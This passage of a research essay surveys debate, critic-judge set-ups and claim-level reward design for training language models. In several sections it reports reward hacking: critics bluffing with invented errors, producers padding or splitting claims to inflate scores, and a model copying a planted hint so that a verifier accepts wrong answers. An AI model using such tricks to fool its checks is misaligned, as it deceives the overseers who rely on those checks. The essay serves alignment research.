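In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without any training. Their critic read the answer, decided whether it agreed, and argued for that position. Another version of the post calls this set-up non-adversarial. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the producer defends its answer alone.

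The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right answers and for wrong ones, so it can't do well by accepting everything. The last two columns show the share of its correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the claims itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
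| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had little or no advantage. All five debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone was not enough for debate to help.

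The judge also has to test the objection. One program accepted a request for a three-node tree whose subtree sizes add up to 3. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 5, and the judge recalculated and changed its verdict. In a pairing where debate failed, the critic correctly said that a program broke when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero, although the code had no such handling, and rejected the objection with high confidence.

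Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairings are too few to establish a rule and that the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank under a simpler judge prompt.

When a critic is free to agree, its choice to agree or object is itself evidence for the judge. If it objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection multiplies by nine the odds that the answer is wrong, even before the judge reads the argument. If the critic objects to everything, the judge can learn only from its arguments. Constant-sum rewards push a critic towards always objecting, so some of the benefit that Elasky and colleagues measured could disappear once the critic is trained. A judge that only summarises what the critic said would lose the most.

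### Does the critic have to train?

The case for debate assumes that the critic must improve along with the producer. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) casts some doubt on this. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. Choosing the solutions with the best scores simulated training the producer, and choosing the most damaging critiques simulated training the critic, so the researchers could strengthen each role separately.

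On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the producer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the decline. Choosing the most damaging critiques rather than ordinary ones made no significant further difference on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. The critic was instructed not to concede, so it was adversarial even before any selection.

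The result doesn't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic, because the estimates become noisier as the selection gets stricter. A commenter who analysed the data further found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

One published example also shows that a damaging critique can get details wrong. A random walker starts at the centre of a star with two arms, each one step long, and the problem asks how many moves it needs on average to visit both ends. The producer's formula gives 6. One critique also arrived at 6, called the match accidental, and left the producer with a 59% chance of winning. Another arrived at 4, and the producer's chance fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one move to reach the first end and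 an average of four more to reach the other (this check is not Arcadia Alignment's). The winning critique was right that the formula fails but wrong about the value, and the judge could not work through the problem because it had to answer with one word.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. In their preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, though the paper again gives no figures. The difference may arise because sampling only picks the best of several solutions to one question and leaves the model unchanged, while training can teach the model a trick that works on every question, as the producer in *RLAC* learned to do against its frozen critic. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, the producer's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did.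 They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from question to question.

### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and Arcadia Alignment all found that a critic usually made the producer's answers more accurate. Both training studies also produced critics that bluffed, but they differ on whether the bluffing misled the judge.

One likely reason is length. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, or roughly 500 to 600 words, compared with at most 150 in the runs of Kenton and colleagues. Another is the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. When the researchers took away its reasoning, it too accepted invented errors. The order of turns may also matter, since the extra round gave the last word to the producer in one study and to the critic in the other. Kenton and colleagues add that the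 Qwen model could already solve most of the easier MATH problems at the start, which left less to learn. Nobody has varied all these factors in one experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

Mathematics may also be an awkward test. Elasky and colleagues found in pilot debates that models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps. When the verdict depends only on the final answer, a critic that points out a real error in such a solution is arguing for the wrong verdict. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A judge that sees a flawed step may have to solve the problem again to know whether the answer is right.

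None of these experiments let the producer choose how many claims to make. It had to submit one answer per question, and Kenton and colleagues told it that every problem was solvable. The results show that a critic can stop a producer from persuading the judge to accept a wrong answer, but not that debate would have prevented the lists of six targets in the word game. If the producer could abstain, a harsh critic might well lead it to do so even when it knows the right answer. Suppose acceptance earns 1, rejection earns −1 and abstention earns 0. At the acceptance rates in the invented table, an answer that is certainly right earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than abstaining.

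### A flaw that neither side can find

A producer can benefit from over-output by making its argument longer, even against an honest critic. Suppose an argument has 100 plausible steps and exactly one is false. A judge who checks three steps at random finds the flaw 3% of the time. With ten steps the chance would be 30%, and with a thousand it would be 0.3%. Each true but unnecessary step makes the judge less likely to find the flaw. Such dilution did little for the producer in the word game because extra targets were usually false, but true steps are easy to add to an argument.

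In an obfuscated argument, the critic can't find the flaw, and the producer may not know where it is either. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trace the problem to a 2020 post by Barnes. In their example, a producer breaks a simple arithmetic claim into subclaims about prime numbers or discrete logarithms, which may take far more computation to check than the original claim.

In the older form of recursive debate, the critic picks one subclaim to attack, and the debate continues on that subclaim alone. If one of 100 steps is false and the critic has to guess which, it picks the right one 1% of the time. It could truthfully say there must be an error somewhere, but a critic facing a sound argument could say the same, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. Lying is then easier than refuting a lie, and debate relies on the opposite.

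### Probabilities in place of an accusation

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the critic to locate the flaw. Guan and Hou describe a round as follows.

1. The prover, who is the producer, makes a claim and breaks it down into subclaims.
2. The estimator, who takes the critic's place, gives every subclaim a probability of being true.
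3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it considers most mistaken.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a trusted checker can verify what is left.

The estimator loses reward for inaccurate probabilities, and the prover gains by exposing them.

In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99%, which is the right amount of doubt if it suspects one error and has no idea where it is. The prover gains much only by picking a step where 99% is badly wrong. The only such step is the false one, and picking it would reveal the flaw in the prover's own argument. On any other step, the prover can show only that 99% should have been 100%. With a squared-error penalty, the estimator loses 0.0001 on a true step and 0.98 on the false one. Lengthening the argument no longer helps the prover hide the flaw, because the estimator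 can spread its doubt over all the steps.

In theory, a prover earns a positive reward on average for a true claim with a suitable argument, and a negative reward for a false claim if the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated.

A suitable argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A chain of 100 necessary steps is not stable. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chain has only a 37% chance. Even if every step is true, the prover has no good way to recover the lost confidence, because it can correct the estimator by only one percentage point at a time. If a conclusion instead needs only 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence to be true, and each has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion is practically certain.

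The protection against obfuscation therefore disadvantages true claims supported only by a fragile argument. A producer may do better by not making such a claim. The guarantees also assume that repeated decomposition reaches checkable subclaims within a manageable number of rounds, and that the estimator plays its best response to the prover's strategy.

### A first attempt at training it

Guan and Hou report what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models. They used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as the trusted checker.

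Neither role learned much. The estimator's squared error fluctuated without steady improvement, and in the smallest model its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's reward was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate after training, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

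Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the theory's guarantees and what gradient training can find. The theory describes how players behave once they have found their best strategies, but training may never get them there. The abstention collapse, in which a model stopped answering questions it could get right, is a clear case of training missing the best policy.

Guan and Hou's experiment is weaker evidence for the claim. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so training barely changed it and did not lead it into a bad strategy. The prover in the smallest model received an update every fifth iteration for up to 100 iterations, or at most about 20 updates. Guan and Hou maintain that the failure is not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy checking among the likely causes.

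They did not plant hidden flaws in any argument or measure whether the prover concealed one, so the experiment does not test how well the protocol handles obfuscation. It is also unclear how often useful arguments are stable enough for the guarantees to apply. Guan and Hou propose making the checker reliable first, then training the estimator alone on a curated set of subclaims until its probabilities are accurate. They would test it on deep arguments with hidden flaws only after joint training has become stable.

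## Does scoring each claim separately help?

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim. A designer can similarly reward the producer for each claim separately, so that the producer no longer loses its reward for all the other claims when one is false.

### The same bar for every claim

Suppose a claim earns 1 if it passes the check and loses *L* if the critic catches it. If the claim is true with probability *p* and the critic's miss rate is *m*, making it earns

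1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *L*)

on average. The product (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) is the chance that the critic catches the claim, and 1 + *L* is the difference between passing and failing. The claim is worth making if

*p* > (*L* − *m*/(1 − *m*)) / (1 + *L*).

The bar for each claim is the same as for a single answer when abstaining earns nothing. It doesn't depend on the other claims, so it is the same for the sixth claim as for the first, but it still falls as the critic misses more errors.

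The table returns to the six claims of declining quality, with a penalty of 3.

| Claims made | Chance that the last claim is true | Expected reward, perfect critic | Expected reward, *m* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −1.60 | 2.36 |
| 6 | 0.20 | −3.80 | 2.08 |

If the critic has a miss rate of 60%, the best number of claims rises from two to four. The same critic made all six claims worthwhile under all-or-nothing acceptance with the exponential reward.

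Scoring each claim separately also reduces the damage from correlated misses. When a critic that misses one false claim misses them all, all-or-nothing acceptance favoured six claims at a miss rate of only 20%. Per-claim rewards add up, so the producer's average reward depends only on each claim's chance of being missed, and the producer does best with three claims.

Scoring each claim separately also reduces the harm from false alarms. Suppose a report contains ten true claims, the critic objects to each, and the judge believes 5% of the objections. The producer still scores 8 out of 10 on average, whereas all-or-nothing acceptance would reject the report 40% of the time.

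If all the claims are equally likely to be true, the producer still makes either no claims or the maximum number, as it did under the exponential reward.

### How large should the penalty be?

To hold the bar at *t*, the designer has to set the penalty at

*L* = (*t* + *m*/(1 − *m*)) / (1 − *t*).

For a bar of 0.75, the penalty is 3 if the critic catches every false claim, 7 if it misses half, 15 if it misses three quarters and 39 if it misses 90%. The difference between passing and failing, 1 + *L*, must equal 1/((1 − *t*)(1 − *m*)), so it has to double if the critic catches half as many false claims.

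The right penalty removes the miss rate's effect on the expected reward. In the example, a penalty of 9 at a miss rate of 60% gives exactly the values in the perfect-critic column.

As with single answers, a wrong estimate of the miss rate moves the bar. A penalty of 7, which suits a miss rate of 50%, sets the bar at 0.84 if the true rate is 20% and at 0.375 if it is 80%. Heavy penalties also make answering more likely to lose reward on average, one of the conditions for abstention collapse.

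### Why the miss rate is hard to know

Training records don't show how many wrong responses an automatic check has accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which such a check, the verifier, accepts or rejects each response. It compares a case where every response the verifier accepts is right with a case where the same verifier accepts some wrong ones. The model writes the same responses, receives the same rewards and makes the same updates in both cases, so no monitor that sees only this record can tell them apart.

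A similar argument shows that no correction based on the record alone is guaranteed to work whatever the right answers are. The record would again look the same if the accepted responses that were right had been wrong and the wrong ones had been right. A correction that removes errors in one case would therefore remove right answers in the other. Someone with other knowledge of the task may do better.

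A designer can estimate the miss rate from a sample with trusted labels, but the estimate goes out of date as the producer changes. Suppose half of the producer's false claims are of a kind the critic always catches, and the other half are of a kind it never catches. The miss rate is 50%, so the designer sets the penalty at 7. Training makes the first kind rarer because they lose reward, while the second kind keep earning 1 each. Once 90% of the first kind are gone, the miss rate is 91%. A larger penalty would not discourage the second kind, because it is never applied to them. The formula for the penalty works only if every false claim has the same chance of being caught.

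Moya and colleagues observed such a rise in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair but an earlier error, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject.

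Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were right fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. By these figures, the verifier's miss rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from about 56% to 99%. The researchers built the loophole into the task, so the size of the rise is weak evidence about ordinary training.

In simpler simulations, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, the share of right answers rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. An early estimate of the miss rate can therefore be reassuring just before the problem grows. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) likewise found that a monitor's accuracy before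 training is a poor guide to its performance during training.

Designers can keep updating the check during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model examines 32 outputs every five training steps for a recurring flaw that the reward seems to encourage, which is then added to a list. A judge deducts 0.5 for each listed flaw in an output. Without these penalties, a counselling model's replies averaged more than four such flaws by the end of training, almost three times as many as at the start. With them, the final average was below two, and the model scored 3.80 instead of 3.37 on an outside benchmark. But the method penalises only flaws that the language model detects, so an error that both it and the reward model miss still passes.

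### What happened in factual writing

Some developers already check long factual answers claim by claim. A program splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and counts the supported ones. The reward is often the share of claims that are supported, rather than a fixed gain for each supported claim and a fixed loss for each unsupported one. The producer then does best by making only its safest claim, as a critic rewarded for precision does.

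*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) describes two ways models exploit such a reward: they write shorter answers with fewer facts, or they write true things that don't answer the question. When the researchers asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

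Their own reward has three terms. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, it is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these terms and tested it on six sets of questions.

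| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
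| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The accuracy reward reduced the total number of claims only from about 46 to 40, and the number of supported claims rose, although one might expect such a reward to produce very short answers. Answers lost detail at an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate the most accurate of its own sampled answers. After that stage, 55.9% of claims were supported, but the number of supported claims had fallen to 17.5.

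The extra 1 in the denominator of the first term may explain part of the difference. One true claim earns 1/2, while nine true claims earn 9/10. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this term rewards extra claims even when the share of supported ones stays the same.

The detail reward further lowers the threshold for adding a claim. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, adding another claim raises the expected reward from the first term alone if the claim has more than a 73% chance of being true. Including the detail reward with λ set to 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 65%.

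With the accuracy and relevance terms in place, raising λ from zero to 0.1 added about 15 supported and 6 unsupported claims per answer. The extra claims were nearly as accurate as the rest, but the judge preferred the answers less often. Because most of the padding was true, a larger penalty for false claims would not have removed it. Only the relevance term discouraged it, and that term was too weak at λ = 0.1.

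Padding can also consist of false claims. Wong and colleagues built a biography task that rewards the number of factual claims, the share that are true and the general quality of the writing. Their model could exploit this reward by adding many claims, even if a smaller share of them were true.

### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including Chen and colleagues' method, and compared them on the same model and questions. None improved significantly on the untrained model, except in two results on long answers.

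Their rerun of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence against the published gains. In the original set-up, the supported share on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. The relevance finding is more informative. In 36% of the method's biographies, at least one claim was supported but irrelevant to the prompt. Across all the methods that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the supported share by 4 to 15 percentage points.

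The choice of evidence source and AI judge also changed the scores more than any training method did. Estimates of a critic's miss rate made with these tools would probably differ for each combination of source and judge. Human checks would help, but Chen and colleagues did not use them, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

### Splitting one fact into three

When each claim is scored separately, the total reward depends on what counts as one claim. Suppose the analyst writes that a company opened a factory in Poland in 2019. The analyst is sure of everything except the year, which has an even chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 and a perfect critic, the sentence loses 1 on average if it counts as a single claim, so the analyst should leave it out. If the analyst instead writes that the company opened a factory, that the factory is in Poland and that it opened in 2019, the first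 two claims together earn 2 and the third loses 1 on average, so the same information earns a total of 1.

Splitting a claim can be useful because it shows the judge which part is doubtful. But an analyst who is sure of the year earns 3 points for the split version and 1 for the original, even though the reader learns nothing more.

Repetition can raise scores in the same way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models often repeat early solution steps that earn partial credit. To counter this, it deducts 0.3 from an answer that goes in circles without reaching the right result. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that names emotions. The scoring ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and gave the model more chances of a match. The model wrote long lists, and the researchers added a penalty based on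 the number of words it listed and the number in the correct answer.

Another remedy is to decide in advance which facts count. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question and adds a penalty for long or redundant answers. If each item on a checklist can earn credit only once, splitting or repeating a claim does not raise the score. But a true and useful fact may get no credit if it is missing from the list.

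*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes back to all-or-nothing acceptance. An answer earns 1 only if the evidence supports every claim in it, and it loses reward if it contains little relevant information. Under this rule, splitting a true fact into several claims earns nothing extra, and including any uncertain claim could lose the whole reward.

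### Limiting how many claims count

A designer can also cap the number of claims that earn reward. One common measure, F1@*K*, combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims divided by *K*, and counts any number above *K* as *K*. Until an answer has *K* supported claims, the score equals

2*F* / (*T* + *K*).

Until an answer has *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises the score if its chance of being true is above half the current score, the same rule that applied to a critic rewarded for F1. If 15 of 20 claims are supported, a *K* of 20 gives a score of 0.75 and a threshold of 37.5%. A *K* of 100 gives a score of 0.25 and a threshold of 12.5%, so setting *K* far above the natural length of an answer encourages padding. Once the answer has *K* supported claims, a further claim raises the score only if its chance of being true is above the share of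 existing claims that are supported.

Amatya and colleagues set *K* at 19 or 20 for their evaluation, based on the median number of claims in earlier answers. *FactAlign*, one of the methods they retrained, uses a *K* of 100 to choose which answers the model should learn from.

A cap limits padding, but the producer can still fill the space below it with trivial truths. To discourage these, the designer can deduct a small amount for every claim, as the audit penalty did for the critic's reports, and give more credit for claims that matter. If a trivial truth earns 0.05 and the deduction is 0.1, the producer scores higher by leaving it out. Someone still has to judge how much credit each claim deserves, and that judgement may be as easy to manipulate as the original check.

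### Checking a random sample

A stronger reviewer may have time to check only some of the claims. Suppose the reviewer checks three claims at random without error, the penalty is 3, and 30% of the producer's claims are false. A report with ten claims scores 6.4 on average, and one with twenty scores 16.4. Each added claim of the same quality adds a full point because the reviewer still catches 0.9 false claims on average. Per-claim scoring therefore doesn't maintain a constant standard of accuracy if the number of claims grows but the number of checks doesn't.

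The designer can correct this by dividing the difference between the passing and failing scores by the sampling rate. If the reviewer checks one claim in ten, the difference has to be ten times as large. For a bar of 0.75, it rises from 4 to 40, so with a reward of 1 for passing, the penalty for failing is 39.

The correction is right on average but makes the reward noisy. A false claim earns −3 on average at any sampling rate, but the standard deviation is 4 if the reviewer checks half the claims, 12 if the reviewer checks one in ten, and about 40 if the reviewer checks one in a hundred. Training therefore needs nine times as many false claims to estimate the average equally well when the reviewer checks one in ten instead of half.

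Group normalisation can also cancel the correction when the reviewer catches only one output in a group, just as it cancelled the penalty for a rare wrong answer.

### An experiment with selective audits

In the digit task, Moya and colleagues tested a method similar to the random reviews that Agarwal and colleagues proposed, but they audited whole answers and had no critic. Their method corrects the model's update directly instead of changing the reward. One round goes as follows.

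1. The model writes 16 answers, eight for each of two prompts, and the verifier accepts or rejects each.
2. Each accepted answer has a fixed chance of an audit, which reveals whether it is right.
3. The method uses the audited errors to estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors less common. Each error counts with a weight of one divided by the audit probability, to stand in for those that nobody audited.
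4. It removes the part of this correction that would affect how often the verifier accepts answers, and applies the rest along with the ordinary update.

The last step protects right answers, which can become rarer when a change makes similar errors rarer. If the overall acceptance rate keeps growing as before while accepted errors decline, right answers must become more common. This assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer.

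| Training | Right answers | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audits of half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Audits of a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The figures after training are averages over five runs. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept nearly all of the benefit of auditing them all, with 72 audits per run instead of 293. The fourth step mainly made learning faster. With full audits, 85.0% of answers on a separate set of prompts were right after five rounds, compared with 65.6% without that step, but by the end the version without it did at least as well.

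The test favoured auditing. The model could already solve the task some of the time, the audits were always correct, and most of the accepted errors probably came from copying the hint, so a few audits were enough to expose the problem. A report with many unrelated errors would need more audits.

The experiment also avoided the largest source of noise. The researchers rescaled every correction, whatever its original size, to be at least as large as the ordinary update. This cancels the weight in the third step, because every accepted answer had the same probability of being audited. The results suggest that sparse audits can still move training in the right direction, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a rare audit brings a penalty of 39.

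### Claims that only count together

Some outputs are useful only if all their parts are right. Suppose a proof has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of being correct. With a penalty of 3 and a perfect critic, every step exceeds the 0.75 threshold, and the proof earns 2 on average even though it has only an 11% chance of being valid.

For the whole proof to have at least a 75% chance of being valid, each of its ten steps needs about a 97% chance of being correct, which requires a penalty of 34. With twenty steps, the penalty must be about 69. The right penalty again depends on the number of claims, so per-claim scoring loses its main advantage.

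Some flaws don't belong to any single claim. Two distant clauses of a draft law may together create a loophole, or a sales forecast may rest on two assumptions that are each plausible but can't both be true. A critic that checks one claim at a time would miss these flaws.

A designer can score such parts as a unit. In the market report, separate figures can earn separate rewards, while the forecast and its assumptions pass or fail together. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines the two levels of scoring for questions that take several steps of reasoning. It averages the factual accuracy of the steps, so extra steps don't raise the reward by themselves, and it adds a separate reward for the right final answer, which requires an answer key. If a critic is the only check, scoring the parts as a unit brings back all-or-nothing acceptance for that unit, so one missed flaw, or one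 false alarm that is believed, decides its whole reward.
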